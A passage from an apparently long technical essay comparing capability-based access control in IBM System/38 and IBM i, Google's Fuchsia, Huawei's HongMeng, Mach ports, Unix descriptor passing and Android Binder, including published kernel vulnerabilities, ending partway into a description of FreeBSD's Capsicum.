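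Addresses were 64 bits long, enough that the system never had to reuse an object's identifier. The hardware handled only 48 of those bits. The system stored the other 16 in a header with each segment and compared them when a program used the address. An old pointer to a deleted object therefore caused an exception instead of giving access to whatever had replaced it. CHERI has to scan memory to get a similar result, though it protects much smaller objects.

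The store also let the System/38 read capabilities back from disk safely, which the designers of CAL-TSS had been unable to do. The System/38 wrote each 512-byte page with an extra 8-byte header that recorded whether the page contained pointers and where the first one was. It saved the tags for the whole page in unused bytes of that first pointer. When the page returned to memory, the hardware rebuilt the tags. A pointer could therefore stay in a stored object for years and still work.

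Programmers had no direct way to force a change to disk immediately, which was a disadvantage for applications such as payroll and banking. IBM's operating system dealt with this by letting them set how often it backed up each object.

### Tagged pointers and the translator

Programs could read the System/38's 16-byte pointers, but changing any part of one turned off its tag and made it useless. Frank Soltis, one of the machine's designers, stressed in a later book that tags do not prevent changes to pointers. In the passage, which Randy Mangham quotes on a mailing list, Soltis explains that the system detects the change when a program next uses the pointer. This needed less hardware than blocking the change.

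The other part of the protection was a translator. Compilers for the System/38 produced instructions for an idealized machine, and the system translated these into machine code for the real processor. It stored the result in a program object whose contents programmers couldn't examine or alter. Dahlby and colleagues present the translation mainly as a way to get high-level instructions without the overhead of interpreting them each time. It also meant that programmers had no normal way to run their own machine code.

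That restriction became essential on later machines. The AS/400 replaced the System/38 in 1988, and IBM later moved it to PowerPC processors. According to *The PowerPC AS Tagged Memory Extensions*, these processors let unprivileged programs set tags, so a user who could run arbitrary machine code could forge any pointer. The system is secure only if the translator always produces safe code, which must check the tag after every pointer load. IBM's design is therefore less like CHERI than like a memory-safe language that uses tags to speed up its checks.

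Soltis's book says that the translator never generates the tag instructions for ordinary programs and that only the system's internal code uses them. But *Below MI* (2024), a study by the security company Silent Signal, examined translated C programs on a POWER9 machine and found instructions that set tags. IBM may have changed the translator after Soltis wrote, or Soltis may have simplified. The translator has to be correct, because its output can create valid pointers.

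### Pointers with and without rights

The System/38 had two kinds of pointer to an object. An authorized pointer contained rights, so it was a capability in the usual sense. An unauthorized pointer identified an object but contained no rights, so when a program used one, the machine checked the user's profile, a stored record of what that user owned and could access.

Suppose a manager owns the payroll data and wants a clerk to be able to read it. With an unauthorized pointer, the manager must also grant access to the clerk's profile. The machine checks that profile whenever the clerk's program uses the pointer, and the manager can cancel the grant at any time. If the manager passes an authorized pointer instead, the clerk's program can use it without a grant or a profile check. The clerk can pass the pointer on to another program, which gets the same rights. The manager cannot take those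 rights back as long as the data exists.

Levy explains that IBM let an object's owner decide case by case whether revocation or speed mattered more. None of the earlier machines in Levy's book supported revocation. But unauthorized pointers made sharing more awkward. If the payroll data consisted of many linked segments, the manager could not share all of it by passing a pointer to the first, because the clerk's profile needed a separate grant for each segment. Authorized pointers avoided this, but only a user with special authority over an object could create one.

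IBM's version of a protected procedure also relied on profiles. A program's owner could have it run with the owner's profile as well as the caller's, so it could use data the caller could not reach. A similar arrangement caused the confused deputy problem at Tymshare, so the programmer has to take care when such a program lets its caller name an output file.

### Why IBM took the rights out of pointers

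IBM later stopped ordinary programs from using authorized pointers. There are two common explanations, both traceable to Soltis. According to one account, which cites his 1997 book *Inside the AS/400*, IBM removed them in Version 1 Release 3 of the AS/400's operating system because pointers that nobody could revoke had come to look like a security risk.

The other explanation comes from a message that Carr (1998) passed on to a mailing list in *Capability Based Addressing*. In it, Soltis says IBM had to remove capabilities from pointers in all user code to obtain C2, a US government security rating. Soltis adds that the operating system's own code still used them, but concludes that the AS/400 is "NOT a capability-based machine".

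The two explanations are compatible. The C2 criteria required a system to let owners control access by individual users and to limit how access rights spread. Any holder could copy an authorized pointer and no owner could cancel it, which was hard to reconcile with those requirements. The rating was probably the immediate reason for the change, and authorized pointers were a problem because they could not be revoked. Soltis was in a good position to know, though the message was written some years after the event and reached the list second-hand.

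The date is less certain. IBM's *AS/400 Security and Auditing Considerations Release 2* appeared in February 1990, so Release 3 probably came out later that year or soon after. *Security level 40* notes that programs created before Release 3 lack a "validation value", which the system uses to detect tampering. IBM was evidently strengthening security in Release 3, which makes the date plausible, but the page doesn't mention authorized pointers.

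IBM restricted pointers more than once. According to a mailing list post by bvining (1999), *MATCTX (was Detecting changing objects...)*, a later change in Version 2 Release 3 stopped user programs at the higher security settings from using pointers to the system's internal objects, even pointers they had obtained legitimately. Some programs had to call IBM's approved interfaces instead. The post gives security, integrity and auditing as the reasons. People who remember only that IBM "removed" pointer access may be combining the two changes.

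IBM's *Resolve System Pointer (RSLVSP)* shows the effect of the first change. It describes the instruction that finds an object by name and returns a pointer to it. The instruction still has an operand for the rights to put in the pointer, but the system ignores this operand when an ordinary user program supplies it.

IBM could in principle have kept capabilities and made them revocable with Redell's forwarding objects. Miller and Shapiro reject supposed proofs that capability systems cannot revoke access, because those proofs omit this kind of indirection. But IBM already had a profile check that supported revocation, and most business programs presumably didn't depend on pointers with rights. Using that check everywhere was a much smaller change than redesigning how programs shared objects.

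### What remains in IBM i

The operating system is now called IBM i and runs on IBM's Power servers. Silent Signal tested version 7.4 and found that it still had the single-level store, the 16-byte pointers, the tags and the translator. The tags no longer need special memory modules, because IBM encodes them in the error-correcting bits that its servers' memory already has.

This architecture protects pointers much better than the data they point to. In one of Silent Signal's tests, a C program wrote five letters into a four-character buffer. The extra data overwrote part of a neighbouring number, and the program continued without an error. CHERI's bounds could have stopped the write, but IBM i checks only that pointer arithmetic stays within the same segment of up to 16 megabytes.

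Silent Signal also tested how much depends on the translator's checks. Its researchers used high-level administrative access to replace one check in a translated program with an instruction that did nothing. The program could then read and write other users' memory, including the security officer's, subject only to the protection on individual pages. This wasn't a practical attack, since it required more access than an attacker would normally have, but it shows why IBM has to keep users from supplying machine code. At the commonly used security settings, all processes share one address space, and most of the separation between them depends on translated code behaving properly.

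IBM i has several security levels. MC Press Online, a publication for IBM i users, warns that at levels 20 and 30 an application can use a pointer to change a database file directly, which bypasses any auditing and, in rare cases, some permission checks. Level 40 blocks such interfaces, and IBM's *Operating System/400 (5722-SS1)* lists it as the default. Level 50 is stricter and was part of IBM's work to meet the C2 security rating, but Silent Signal reports that few customers use it, probably because it breaks some existing software.

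What an ordinary program may do depends on the user's profile. According to an IBM support page, the system first checks the user's authority to the library that contains an object, then to the object itself. For a database file, it checks when the program opens the file, not at each operation. An open file is therefore a little like a capability, since the program can presumably keep using it after the owner withdraws permission. But as with a Unix file descriptor, the user's account determines whether the program can open the file.

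Reliable figures for the number of IBM i systems in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. IBM is still developing the product and released version 7.6 in April 2025. In *Simple IBM i (AS/400) hacking*, pz (2022) reports that security testers find the system running critical operations in banks, telecoms companies and other large firms, often through green-on-black terminals that few employees understand. This is useful evidence that important organizations depend on IBM i, but testers see only the companies that hire them.

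IBM's line passes the first two tests of success, because it shipped and is still in use more than four decades later. The System/38 passed the third only in part, since owners could choose between capabilities and profile checks. Ordinary programs have failed it since IBM removed authorized pointers. On IBM i, a program still needs a tagged pointer to reach an object, and these pointers are still hard to forge. But a payroll program can obtain one by name, and what it can then do depends on the account it runs under, so it relies on ambient authority.

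### The advantages of a single vendor

IBM controlled the processor, the translator and the operating system, which made it much easier to introduce and keep tagged memory. IBM could add an instruction to its processors and have its own translator use it, without waiting for a public standard or for other companies to update their compilers. CHERI's developers, by contrast, need chip designers, compiler teams and operating system projects to adopt compatible changes.

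The translator also gave IBM unusual freedom to change the hardware. Dahlby and colleagues had wanted customers to benefit from new technology without depending on the details of a particular processor. Because programs used instructions for an idealized machine, IBM could move the AS/400 to PowerPC and translate those instructions into new machine code. In the 1998 message, Soltis said that even larger addresses would require some changes to the operating system but none to users' programs. From 1997, IBM could use the same processor chips in the AS/400 and its Unix machines because the chips had one mode with tags and another without. Sales of the Unix machines could then help pay for hardware that supported tags.

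The same control makes the design hard to reuse or examine. IBM never published the tag extensions, so outsiders worked them out from patents, scattered documents and experiments. Silent Signal had to build its own analysis tools before it could study translated programs. Some parts of the hardware, such as a built-in check for 16-megabyte segments, are specific to IBM i, and few other operating systems could use them. Because customers could reach the hardware only through IBM's software, IBM could remove capabilities from their programs without changing the processor.

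## Fuchsia and HongMeng in consumer devices

Google and Huawei, like IBM, control both an operating system and many of the devices that run it, and each has used that position to ship a new capability-based microkernel. Google's Fuchsia has run on Nest Hub smart displays since 2021. Huawei's HongMeng kernel runs in phones, cars and routers, but Huawei found capability checks too slow for some of the kernel's most frequent operations and added a faster mechanism.

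### Handles and rights in Zircon

Zircon, Fuchsia's kernel, has no user accounts. Programs use handles to refer to kernel objects such as processes, blocks of memory and message channels, and the kernel records a set of rights with each handle. Suppose a photo viewer needs a decoder in another process to read a compressed picture. The viewer creates a memory object for the picture and gets back a handle. According to Fuchsia's *Life of a handle in FIDL*, this handle starts with the rights to read, write and map the memory, read and set its properties, duplicate the handle, and transfer it to another process.

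The decoder needs only some of these rights, so the viewer can duplicate its handle to the memory and leave out the right to write. Fuchsia's *zx_handle_duplicate* states that a duplicate can't have more rights than the original. The viewer then sends the new handle through a channel, a two-ended connection that carries both data and handles. If the viewer also removes the transfer right when sending it, the decoder can't pass the handle on, but it can still copy the picture's contents into any channel it has.

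### How a component gets network access

Fuchsia divides software into components, and each component has a manifest that lists the services it uses and provides. If the photo viewer needs to download pictures, it gets network access as follows:

1. The viewer's manifest contains a "use" line for the service that opens network connections. Fuchsia's *Common capabilities* gives its name as `fuchsia.posix.socket.Provider`, and lists a separate service for looking up internet addresses.
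2. The component that contains the viewer must have an "offer" line that passes the service down to it. Fuchsia's documentation also describes "expose" lines, which pass a service up to a parent.
3. The service then appears as a path in the viewer's namespace, its private set of file and service names.
4. When the viewer opens a connection, the standard C library opens this path, and a program called the component manager follows the manifest lines to the network software.
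5. The component manager hands one end of a new channel to the network software. Fuchsia's *Life of a protocol open* notes that it then drops out, and the two components communicate directly.

These offers can be specific. A configuration file from Fuchsia (2024) offers the connection service to two named components, one that checks whether the network is reachable and one that relays connections. A component that receives no offer cannot access the service, regardless of who is using the device.

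The viewer still opens the service by name, as `cp` opens files, but the name works only if somebody has put it in the viewer's own namespace. But the grant is broader than the two file descriptors the shell gives `cat`, because the manifest lines specify a service and no destination. An attacker who takes over the viewer can presumably contact any address the network software can reach. Developers also can't tell in advance whether a route will work, because a software update can break it while the system is running.

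### From the Nest Hub to release F31

Google began work on Fuchsia around 2016. In May 2021 it started replacing the Linux-based system on the first Nest Hub, and 9to5Google's *What’s next for Google’s Fuchsia OS?* noted that the rollout would be a success if almost nobody noticed it. The hardware and the product stayed the same, so the change is good evidence that a capability system can replace a Linux-based one on an inexpensive display, but weaker evidence about computers on which people install their own software.

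Android Authority's *Google is bringing Fuchsia OS to Android devices* (2024) recalls rumours from 2018 that Google meant to put Fuchsia on phones and PCs and eventually replace Android and ChromeOS. Google cancelled an ambitious touch interface that year, but in 2021 it still had a bare-bones version for desktops and laptops. In January 2023 Google laid off about 12,000 people across the company, and press reports said Fuchsia lost around 16% of its roughly 400 staff. By mid-2024 Fuchsia had reached three products, all of them Nest Hub displays, and Android Authority thought the plan to replace Android was very distant, if not abandoned.

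Two later projects gave Fuchsia smaller roles alongside existing software. Microfuchsia, which Google started in April 2024, is a stripped-down version that runs in a virtual machine. Google was preparing to include it in Android, perhaps to run sensitive tasks in isolation, but hadn't explained why. Starnix lets Fuchsia run unmodified Linux programs.

Like KeyNIX, the Unix layer on KeyKOS, Starnix has to recreate user accounts because Linux programs expect them. The release notes for version F31 (Fuchsia, 2026) list fixes for flaws in the handling of user and group IDs that had let programs gain extra privileges. They also mention work on SELinux, a Linux system of access rules, and on Binder, Android's message-passing mechanism. Zircon can limit what Starnix as a whole can reach, but programs inside Starnix depend on it to enforce Linux's rules. To reduce overhead, Starnix also now gets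 one large memory object from Zircon and divides it among its programs itself, according to a 2025 Fuchsia roadmap.

Google released F31 on 22 July 2026. Its notes list hundreds of changes, including better estimates of battery charge, fixes for phone calls over Bluetooth, and USB information for Android applications. Nest Hubs have no battery, so Google is probably also developing Fuchsia for a portable device, but release notes can't show whether such a product will reach customers. Schoon (2026), in *Google rolling out minor Nest Hub update*, reports that Fuchsia firmware with a version number starting with 31 began to reach all three Nest Hub models on 20 October. Google described the update only as bug fixes and improvements, including critical security updates.

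### Security research on Zircon

In 2020 the French security company Quarkslab spent a few days looking for bugs in Fuchsia. *Playing around with the Fuchsia operating system* describes ordinary programming errors in the USB and Bluetooth software, such as trusting a length supplied by a device. These components run as separate processes on Fuchsia, so most of the bugs could at worst crash or compromise a single process, whereas comparable errors in a Linux driver can expose the whole kernel. Quarkslab also found two bugs in Fuchsia's kernel, Zircon. One let a program crash the kernel, and the other let an ordinary process run its own code in the kernel, which Quarkslab demonstrated with two hardware protections absent. Google fixed all the reported bugs.

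*A Kernel Hacker Meets Fuchsia OS* (2022), from the PT SWARM research team at the security company Positive Technologies, describes a test of Fuchsia's capability rules. The researcher wrote an unprivileged component whose manifest requested the kernel's log, which can reveal information useful to an attacker. The component manager refused because no parent had offered the log. The researcher then found that a system call meant to require a special handle would open the same log, because the kernel skipped the check when the program supplied an empty handle. Google confirmed the flaw, which became CVE-2022-0882.

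The researcher also found that Zircon's kernel addresses were the same at every boot, although the code was supposed to randomize them. The researcher then took complete control of the kernel, but did so using a bug they had added and again without two hardware protections. The attack therefore shows what someone could do with a serious kernel bug, not that the released system contained one.

The log flaw arose because Zircon's code failed to apply the kernel's own sound rules, not because a program forged a capability. seL4's proof rules out this kind of error for the code it covers. Zircon would be much harder to verify, since PT SWARM counted over 170 system calls, far more than a typical microkernel has. The vulnerability database Vulners lists another permissions failure, from 2022, that let a program change memory it had no right to modify. A Vulners search for Fuchsia shows only four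 entries, but this is weak evidence of security because few outsiders have studied the system and its products run almost no third-party software.

### The overhead of capabilities in HongMeng

Huawei had started HongMeng by about 2017. *Microkernel Goes General* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail what happened when its engineers put a microkernel into phones. With all system services in separate processes, a phone averaged 41,000 messages per second between processes, roughly 70 times as many as a router, so small delays that hardly mattered on a router became noticeable.

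Capabilities caused one of these delays. When a program first uses a new page of its own memory, the processor raises a page fault and the system has to supply the page. In HongMeng's original design, the kernel sent a message to a separate memory manager, which chose a page. The page table was a kernel object behind a capability, so the memory manager had to go back through the kernel to write to it. This made such faults take up to 3.4 times as long as on Linux, and phones averaged 27,000 of them per second.

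The effect on users was smaller than that ratio suggests. These faults took about 4% of the time needed to start an app. Handling pages missing from the file cache took another 16%, partly because the file system and the memory manager kept duplicate records and exchanged messages to keep them consistent. This duplication came from dividing the system into separate services, and would have arisen under any kind of access control.

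### Address tokens

Huawei's HongMeng lets trusted services access some kernel objects without calling the kernel. It puts each of these objects on its own page of memory. To grant access, the kernel maps the page into the service's address space, and the address then serves as an "address token". The service can then read the object directly. It can also change the object directly if the page is mapped as writable; otherwise, it must ask the kernel to make any changes.

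On a Raspberry Pi 4, reading an object through a token took 6 processor cycles and writing took 10. The same kind of access took 866 cycles with HongMeng's own capabilities and 526 on seL4. Changing a read-only object took 815 cycles, so tokens save little time when the kernel still has to check the operation.

An address token still has much in common with a capability. A service gains nothing by making up an address, because only the kernel can map the page, and the processor's memory hardware checks every access. EROS used the same hardware when it converted capabilities into page tables for ordinary memory. But a token can only grant read or write access, whereas a capability can permit one particular operation on an object. The kernel also can't monitor what a service does with a writable page, or revoke access from everyone the service has passed it to.

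HongMeng therefore keeps capabilities and uses tokens only for selected objects inside the operating system. It never lets tokens give write access to kernel pointers, for example, because a bad pointer could corrupt the kernel. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tokens may still leak some of the kernel's internal information.

Huawei also changed how the kernel handles page faults. The memory manager now gives the kernel free pages in advance, along with a list of the addresses where it may use them, and the two share these records through address tokens. The kernel can then handle most faults without the memory manager.

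| Page fault | HongMeng before | HongMeng after | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, read | 1,851 ns | 456 ns | 551 ns |
| Phone chip, write | 4,156 ns | 1,816 ns | 1,921 ns |
| Raspberry Pi 4, read | 848 ns | 244 ns | 395 ns |
| Raspberry Pi 4, write | 1,162 ns | 772 ns | 656 ns |

These measurements compare two versions of the same kernel on the same hardware, which few other benchmarks of capability systems do. They don't isolate the effect of the tokens, because the new design also removes a message to the memory manager and the manager's reply.

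### Weaker isolation and Linux compatibility

Huawei also gave up protection on phones by moving the services that most affect speed into the kernel's part of memory, with lighter hardware barriers between them, and by merging the file system with the memory manager. The memory manager can access every application's memory, so a compromised file system on a phone can too. Huawei keeps all the services in separate processes in cars and in the protected area of a phone that handles secrets.

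Compatibility also took a great deal of work. A router needed fewer than 20 drivers, but phones and cars needed more than 700, and Chen and colleagues estimate that rewriting them would have taken over 5,000 person-years. HongMeng instead runs Linux drivers in a separate process that imitates the Linux kernel. Another layer translates applications' Linux system calls, so most existing programs run without recompiling. These programs presumably still open files by name under Linux's user-account permissions, so capabilities do more to separate parts of the operating system from each other than to restrict applications.

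The finished system started 30 popular Android apps in 17% less time than Linux did on the same phone chip, though part of the gain came from Huawei's own scheduling methods. Creating a process took about four times as long as on Linux. Huawei reported in 2024 that HongMeng ran on tens of millions of devices. Most of the paper's authors work for Huawei, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the measurements, but the paper openly describes what Huawei gave up.

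### Company strategy and kernel design

Huawei compromised on capabilities and Google did not, but that may not be why HongMeng spread further than Fuchsia, because the two companies had very different reasons to persist. Google already owned Android and ChromeOS, so Fuchsia had to displace the company's own successful products. Huawei could no longer put Google's apps on new phones after the United States restricted exports to it in 2019. PPC Land's *Huawei launches HarmonyOS NEXT* reports that in October 2024 Huawei launched a version of its operating system that broke with Android completely. Huawei began HongMeng before the restrictions, but they gave the company a strong reason to put the kernel in phones.

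Compatibility is just as hard to separate from the kernel. Chen and colleagues advise developers to support existing software first and introduce new interfaces gradually. Google started with new interfaces, and in 2021 it supported only C++ for outside developers writing Fuchsia programs. Starnix brought Google closer to Huawei's approach. The change fits the earlier experience with EROS, which was fast but had few applications. Still, Google might have kept Fuchsia off phones even with perfect Android support.

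HongMeng's measurements are better evidence about the kernel than either company's sales. They suggest that capability checks alone probably didn't keep Fuchsia off phones, since Huawei could bypass the slowest checks and keep the rest. Zircon may have been too slow for other reasons. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which Zircon's messages took several times as long as those of seL4, which also checks a capability on every call.

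## Mach ports, file descriptor passing and Android Binder

Systems older and far more common than Fuchsia and HongMeng also contain capabilities. Programs on iPhones, Macs and Android phones constantly pass each other unforgeable references held by the kernel. Google counted more than three billion active Android devices in 2021, and Apple reported more than 2.35 billion active devices in January 2025. None of these systems is a capability system as a whole, because each also decides access by user account, program identity or central policy.

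### Mach port rights in macOS and iOS

Mach is a microkernel from Carnegie Mellon University. According to Apple's *Mach Overview*, the Mac's kernel is based on Mach 3.0, but Apple linked Mach and the rest of the kernel into a single address space because direct calls are much faster than messages. As a result, ports connect ordinary processes to each other and to the kernel but don't protect the parts of Apple's kernel from one another.

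A port is a message queue kept by the kernel, and processes hold rights to it. Only one receive right exists for each port, but many processes can hold send rights. A send-once right disappears after one message. Processes refer to their rights by number, so the numbers are handles. Darling's *Mach ports*, documentation from a project that runs Mac programs on Linux, shows how a client finds a server:

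1. The server creates a port, which gives it the receive right, and makes a send right for the same port.
2. It sends the send right to the bootstrap server, a directory of services, along with a name for the directory to list.
3. The client, which starts with a send right to the bootstrap server, asks for that name.
4. The bootstrap server replies with a send right to the server's port. The kernel adds this right to the client's table and gives the client a number for it.
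5. The client sends its request, along with a send-once right for the answer.

The send-once right works like KeyKOS's resume key. Only the server that received it can answer, so another server can't impersonate it.

In Mach, a program that holds a right normally needs no other permission. According to Darling, servers by convention don't check who sent a request. For example, a program that holds the send right to another process's "task port" can change that process's memory, even without running as the administrator. Apple's kernel documentation, *mach_msg*, describes Mach's messaging as "capability-based".

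The rest of macOS and iOS departs from this model. The bootstrap server's names are global, so Apple's sandbox restricts which names a program may look up, and many Apple services check the caller's entitlements, which are signed statements of what a program may do. The `task_for_pid` call turns a process number into a task port. Anyone can guess a process number, so Apple restricts the call with account checks and entitlements. The port that controls the whole machine goes only to processes running as the administrator. Programs also open files by name through the Unix part of the kernel, without using ports.

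### Sending an open file over a Unix socket

The shell gives `cat` its two file descriptors when it starts the program. On Unix systems, a process can also send a descriptor to a program that is already running, over a Unix domain socket, which connects processes on the same machine. Suppose a photo viewer wants a separate decoder to read one picture:

1. The viewer opens the picture by name, and the kernel checks the viewer's account.
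2. The viewer attaches the descriptor to a message and sends it through the socket.
3. The kernel adds an entry for the same open file to the decoder's table and gives the decoder a number for it.
4. The decoder reads the picture. It doesn't need the file's name, and the kernel doesn't check its account's permission to open the file.

Monadical's *sockets 101* contrasts passing a descriptor with sending a path, which the decoder would have to open itself. Kerrisk's clarification to the Linux manual page *unix.7* points out that the message carries a reference to an open file, even though programmers talk about passing a descriptor. The decoder's descriptor number may differ from the viewer's, but both refer to the same open file and share a position in it. If the decoder reads the first thousand bytes, the viewer's next read starts after them.

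Like `cat`, the decoder normally also has its account's ambient authority, so it can still open the user's other files by name. FreeBSD's Capsicum prevents this by removing access to global names.

The two programs also need a way to connect. One can create an unnamed socket before starting the other, but services usually name their sockets. According to Arch Linux's *UNIX(7)*, a socket with a file name has an owner and permissions, but permissions have no effect on Linux's "abstract" socket names. A service with an abstract name may therefore need to check who is calling, using the sender's credentials, which the kernel can supply with a message.

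### References and tokens in Android's Binder

Binder is the part of Android's Linux kernel that carries most messages between processes. Dawoud and Bugiel (2019), in *DroidCap*, describe how it works. An app that wants the phone's location gets it as follows:

1. When the phone starts, the location service registers an object with the Context Manager, Android's directory of system services. Binder creates a reference to the object for the Context Manager.
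2. The app asks the Context Manager for "location". Every process can do this, because handle 0 always refers to the Context Manager.
3. The Context Manager replies with its handle for the location service. Binder notices the handle in the message, creates a new reference for the app, and substitutes the app's own number.
4. The app calls the service through this handle. Binder adds the app's user ID and process number to the message.
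5. The location service looks up whether that user ID has permission to use the location, and answers if it does.

The first four steps could come from a capability system. An app can't gain a reference by making up a number or receiving one in a text file, because Binder creates a reference only when one is passed in a Binder message. But the reference only lets the app make a request, and the permission check in the fifth step depends on the user ID that Android assigns to each app at installation.

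User IDs separate apps from each other but not the parts of a single app. If a messaging app has permission to read contacts, so does the advertising library inside it. An app can move code into an "isolated process" with its own temporary user ID, but that process gets no permissions and the app can't grant it any later. Android also uses SELinux, whose rules assign a type to every process and file and specify which types may interact. Administrators set these rules, and apps can't change them when they divide their code differently.

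Developers can nevertheless use Binder objects as capabilities. Chromium's developer guide *Android IPC Security Considerations* describes a way to do this with "intents", the messages Android apps use to start activities in other apps. The recipient usually can't tell who sent an intent. If two apps already have a Binder connection, they can share a newly created Binder object as a token, which the sender then includes in later intents. If the token matches the recipient's copy, the recipient can conclude that the intent came from an app that holds the token.

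Binder also shows that a message system doesn't have to be especially fast to succeed. In a 2023 test by Google's Alice Ryhl, an empty Binder message and its reply took about 17 microseconds. A call and reply on seL4 take less than half a microsecond on an Arm A57 processor. The gap is large, although the tests used different hardware and Binder does more work per message.

### File pickers

A file picker can give a program access to only the file the user chooses. The user handles something like a capability without knowing it, much as someone who types `cat < foo.txt` has the shell open the file for `cat`.

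On a Mac, a sandboxed text editor normally can't read the user's documents. When the user selects "Open", a separate system process that does have access displays them. Once the user chooses a document, the system extends the editor's sandbox to include it. Apple calls this mechanism Powerbox, a term that designers of capability desktops had used earlier. The editor can save a bookmark that lets it reopen the document after a restart.

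Linux desktops offer a similar service, called a portal, to applications in sandboxes such as Flatpak. A program outside the sandbox shows the file picker, and the chosen file appears in a special directory that the application can read. On Android, the picker returns an address for the document, and the system records that the app has been granted access. When the app opens that address, it can receive an open file descriptor through Binder, whose messages can carry descriptors (Cayrou 2018, *Binder transactions in the bowels of the Linux Kernel*).

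These pickers combine choosing a file with authorizing access to it, so the user doesn't have to answer a separate permission question. Internally, though, the systems often keep access control lists. Dawoud and Bugiel explain that Android stores document grants in a central list by user ID, so an advertising library in the same app can use them too. Applications also aren't always limited to the files the user picks. A Mac program distributed outside Apple's App Store needn't use the sandbox, and some Flatpak applications have access to the user's whole home directory.

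### Errors in counting port rights

A kernel that shares an object among several processes must determine when it can safely delete the object. Apple's kernel counts the references to each port. If the count drops too low, the kernel frees the port while a process still has a right to it, and may then reuse the memory for something else.

Azad (2020) lists a vulnerability from 2016, numbered CVE-2016-7644 in a public catalogue. Two threads calling the same function at once could make the kernel release a port too many times. Apple fixed this in iOS 10.2 by changing how the kernel managed memory.

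Two later cases involved vouchers, kernel objects that carry information along with Mach messages. Azad (2019) describes CVE-2019-6225, in which a kernel function broke the reference-counting rules that Mach's automatically generated message code relied on. A contestant used the flaw to win $200,000 at a hacking competition in November 2018. Azad reported it independently in December, and Apple patched it in January 2019. Beer (2019) found that a group of attackers had also used it. Beer (2022) analyses CVE-2021-1782, in which simultaneous calls could again make the kernel miscount references. Attackers exploited this flaw before Apple fixed it by adding locks in iOS 14.4.

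### Memory bugs in C and Rust versions of Binder

Binder has had similar problems. In October 2019, Google's Project Zero, where Azad and Beer worked, reported that attackers were exploiting a Binder bug that let the kernel use memory after freeing it. Linux developers had fixed the bug in early 2018, but the fix hadn't reached many phones.

*Setting up Binder for the future* (Ryhl, 2023) explains why such bugs were hard to avoid. Binder's roughly 6,000 lines of C used 13 locks and seven reference counters. Even Android's most restricted processes, such as the one that displays web pages in Chrome, can call it directly. Ryhl proposed a version in Rust, whose compiler can enforce many of the rules about who owns an object and when to free it. The Rust version's average message times were within 2% of the C version's in a basic test, though some very large messages took up to 5% longer.

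The Rust version of Binder joined the main Linux kernel in version 6.18, but the C version remains in use during the transition. In July 2026, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64468 kernel* (2026) recorded another case in which the C code could use memory after freeing it. The code read a reference to a process while holding a lock, then released the lock and used the reference when the process might already have died. OSV's *CVE-2026-64469* describes a related error when a thread exits while a process is dying. Developers have patched both.

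Binder's Rust code still had a memory-safety flaw, which NVD's *CVE-2025-68260 Detail* described in December 2025. The flaw was in the list that Binder uses to tell clients when a service has died. After one thread moved the entries to a private list and released the lock, another could still remove an entry as if it were on the original list. Both could then change the same links at once and corrupt memory. The removal was in a section marked "unsafe", where the programmer promises to follow rules that the compiler can't check. The fix takes entries directly off the original list, one at a time.

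Red Hot Cyber's *Linux Kernel CVE-2025-68260 Vulnerability Fixed* (2025) calls this the first CVE for Rust code in the main Linux kernel and describes system crashes as the worst case. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) rates its severity 7.8 out of 10, based on the assumption that an attacker could also read or change data. The published example shows only a crash, but worse effects are hard to rule out because the bug corrupts memory.

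A month earlier, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) had estimated 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Android's Rust code, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust figure comes from one bug in five million lines, which Google caught before release. One flaw in Binder's 5,500 lines of Rust would be a rate of about 180 per million. A single flaw is too small a sample to compare languages, but it suggests that the Android average is a poor predictor for code with this many threads and shared references.

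Some later Rust bugs had milder effects. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23194* describes a bug in handling empty lists of file descriptors, caused by a convention carried over from the C version. A check caught the attempt to write outside the buffer and returned an error. In NVD's *CVE-2026-64466* (2026), a leftover registration could keep two objects referring to each other, so the kernel never freed them. The fix removes the registration when the client gives up its reference.

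### Flaws in the code and flaws in the idea

These bugs were errors in the kernels' own records, mostly caused by several threads using the records at once. None of them shows that the rules for passing capabilities are unsound. In C, such errors can let an attacker overwrite kernel memory, which can defeat access control lists too.

Designers of capability systems still have to keep track of references, but they can limit the damage from an old one, as those of EROS and the System/38 did. Proofs can also help. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* reports a machine-checked proof about part of Rust Binder, but the proof applies to a rewritten model of the code, so it does not yet offer the same assurance as seL4's.

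Other risks come from the capability idea itself. Chromium warns that an app may pass a token on, deliberately or by accident, so a token can show that its holder has access but not the holder's identity. Android's "pending intents" carry a similar risk. They let one app start an action as if another app had started it, so a carelessly written pending intent can give away more authority than its creator intended.

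### Do these systems count as a success?

The case for calling them a success is that they solved a practical problem on billions of devices. Kernel-held references let programs find services, call them and share open files without requiring developers to adopt a new operating system. Mach ports and Binder references have shipped and remain in use, so they pass the first two tests. They also pass part of the third, since a program can't send to a port or call a Binder object without a reference.

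The argument against calling these capability systems is that holding a reference often doesn't determine what a program may do. An Android app can hold a reference to the location service and still be denied location data. Dawoud and Bugiel conclude that Android contains many of the concepts of a capability system but isn't one, because user IDs still provide ambient authority.

The global directories explain much of the difference. If any app can ask for the location service by name, the service has to check who is calling. Fuchsia's separate namespaces avoid this.

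DroidCap tested whether Android could move in the same direction. Dawoud and Bugiel changed Binder so that each reference carried permissions, which the directories set when handing out references. An app could then give part of its authority to a separate process. They used this to divide up an existing messaging app, and reported little loss of speed and full compatibility with older apps. This was a research prototype, but it suggests that Binder itself was not the main obstacle to a capability-based Android. Google would also have had to change how its services granted permissions, and developers would have had to divide up their apps to benefit.

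## Porting studies and adoption counts for Capsicum, seccomp, pledge and containers

Since 2012 FreeBSD has shipped Capsicum, a change to Unix much like the one DroidCap tried on Android. It lets a program give up its ambient authority and continue with only the file descriptors it already holds. Watson, Anderson and colleagues (*Capsicum*, 2010) designed it to give Unix programs some of the protection of systems like EROS without a new operating system. Programs that ignore Capsicum run as before, so developers could adopt it one program at a time, but most have chosen a different sandbox or none.

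### Entering capability mode

Suppose a program makes thumbnails of photographs that strangers upload. It opens `photo.jpg`, decodes it and writes a smaller picture to `small.jpg`. Image decoders have a long history of bugs, so a malicious photograph might take control of the program. With Capsicum, the developer can limit the damage as follows:

1. The program opens both files by name, and the kernel checks the user's account as usual.
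2. The program restricts the two descriptors, so that it can only read from the first and only write to the second.
3. It calls `cap_enter`, which puts it in capability mode. Neither the program nor any process it starts can leave this mode.
4. It decodes the photograph.

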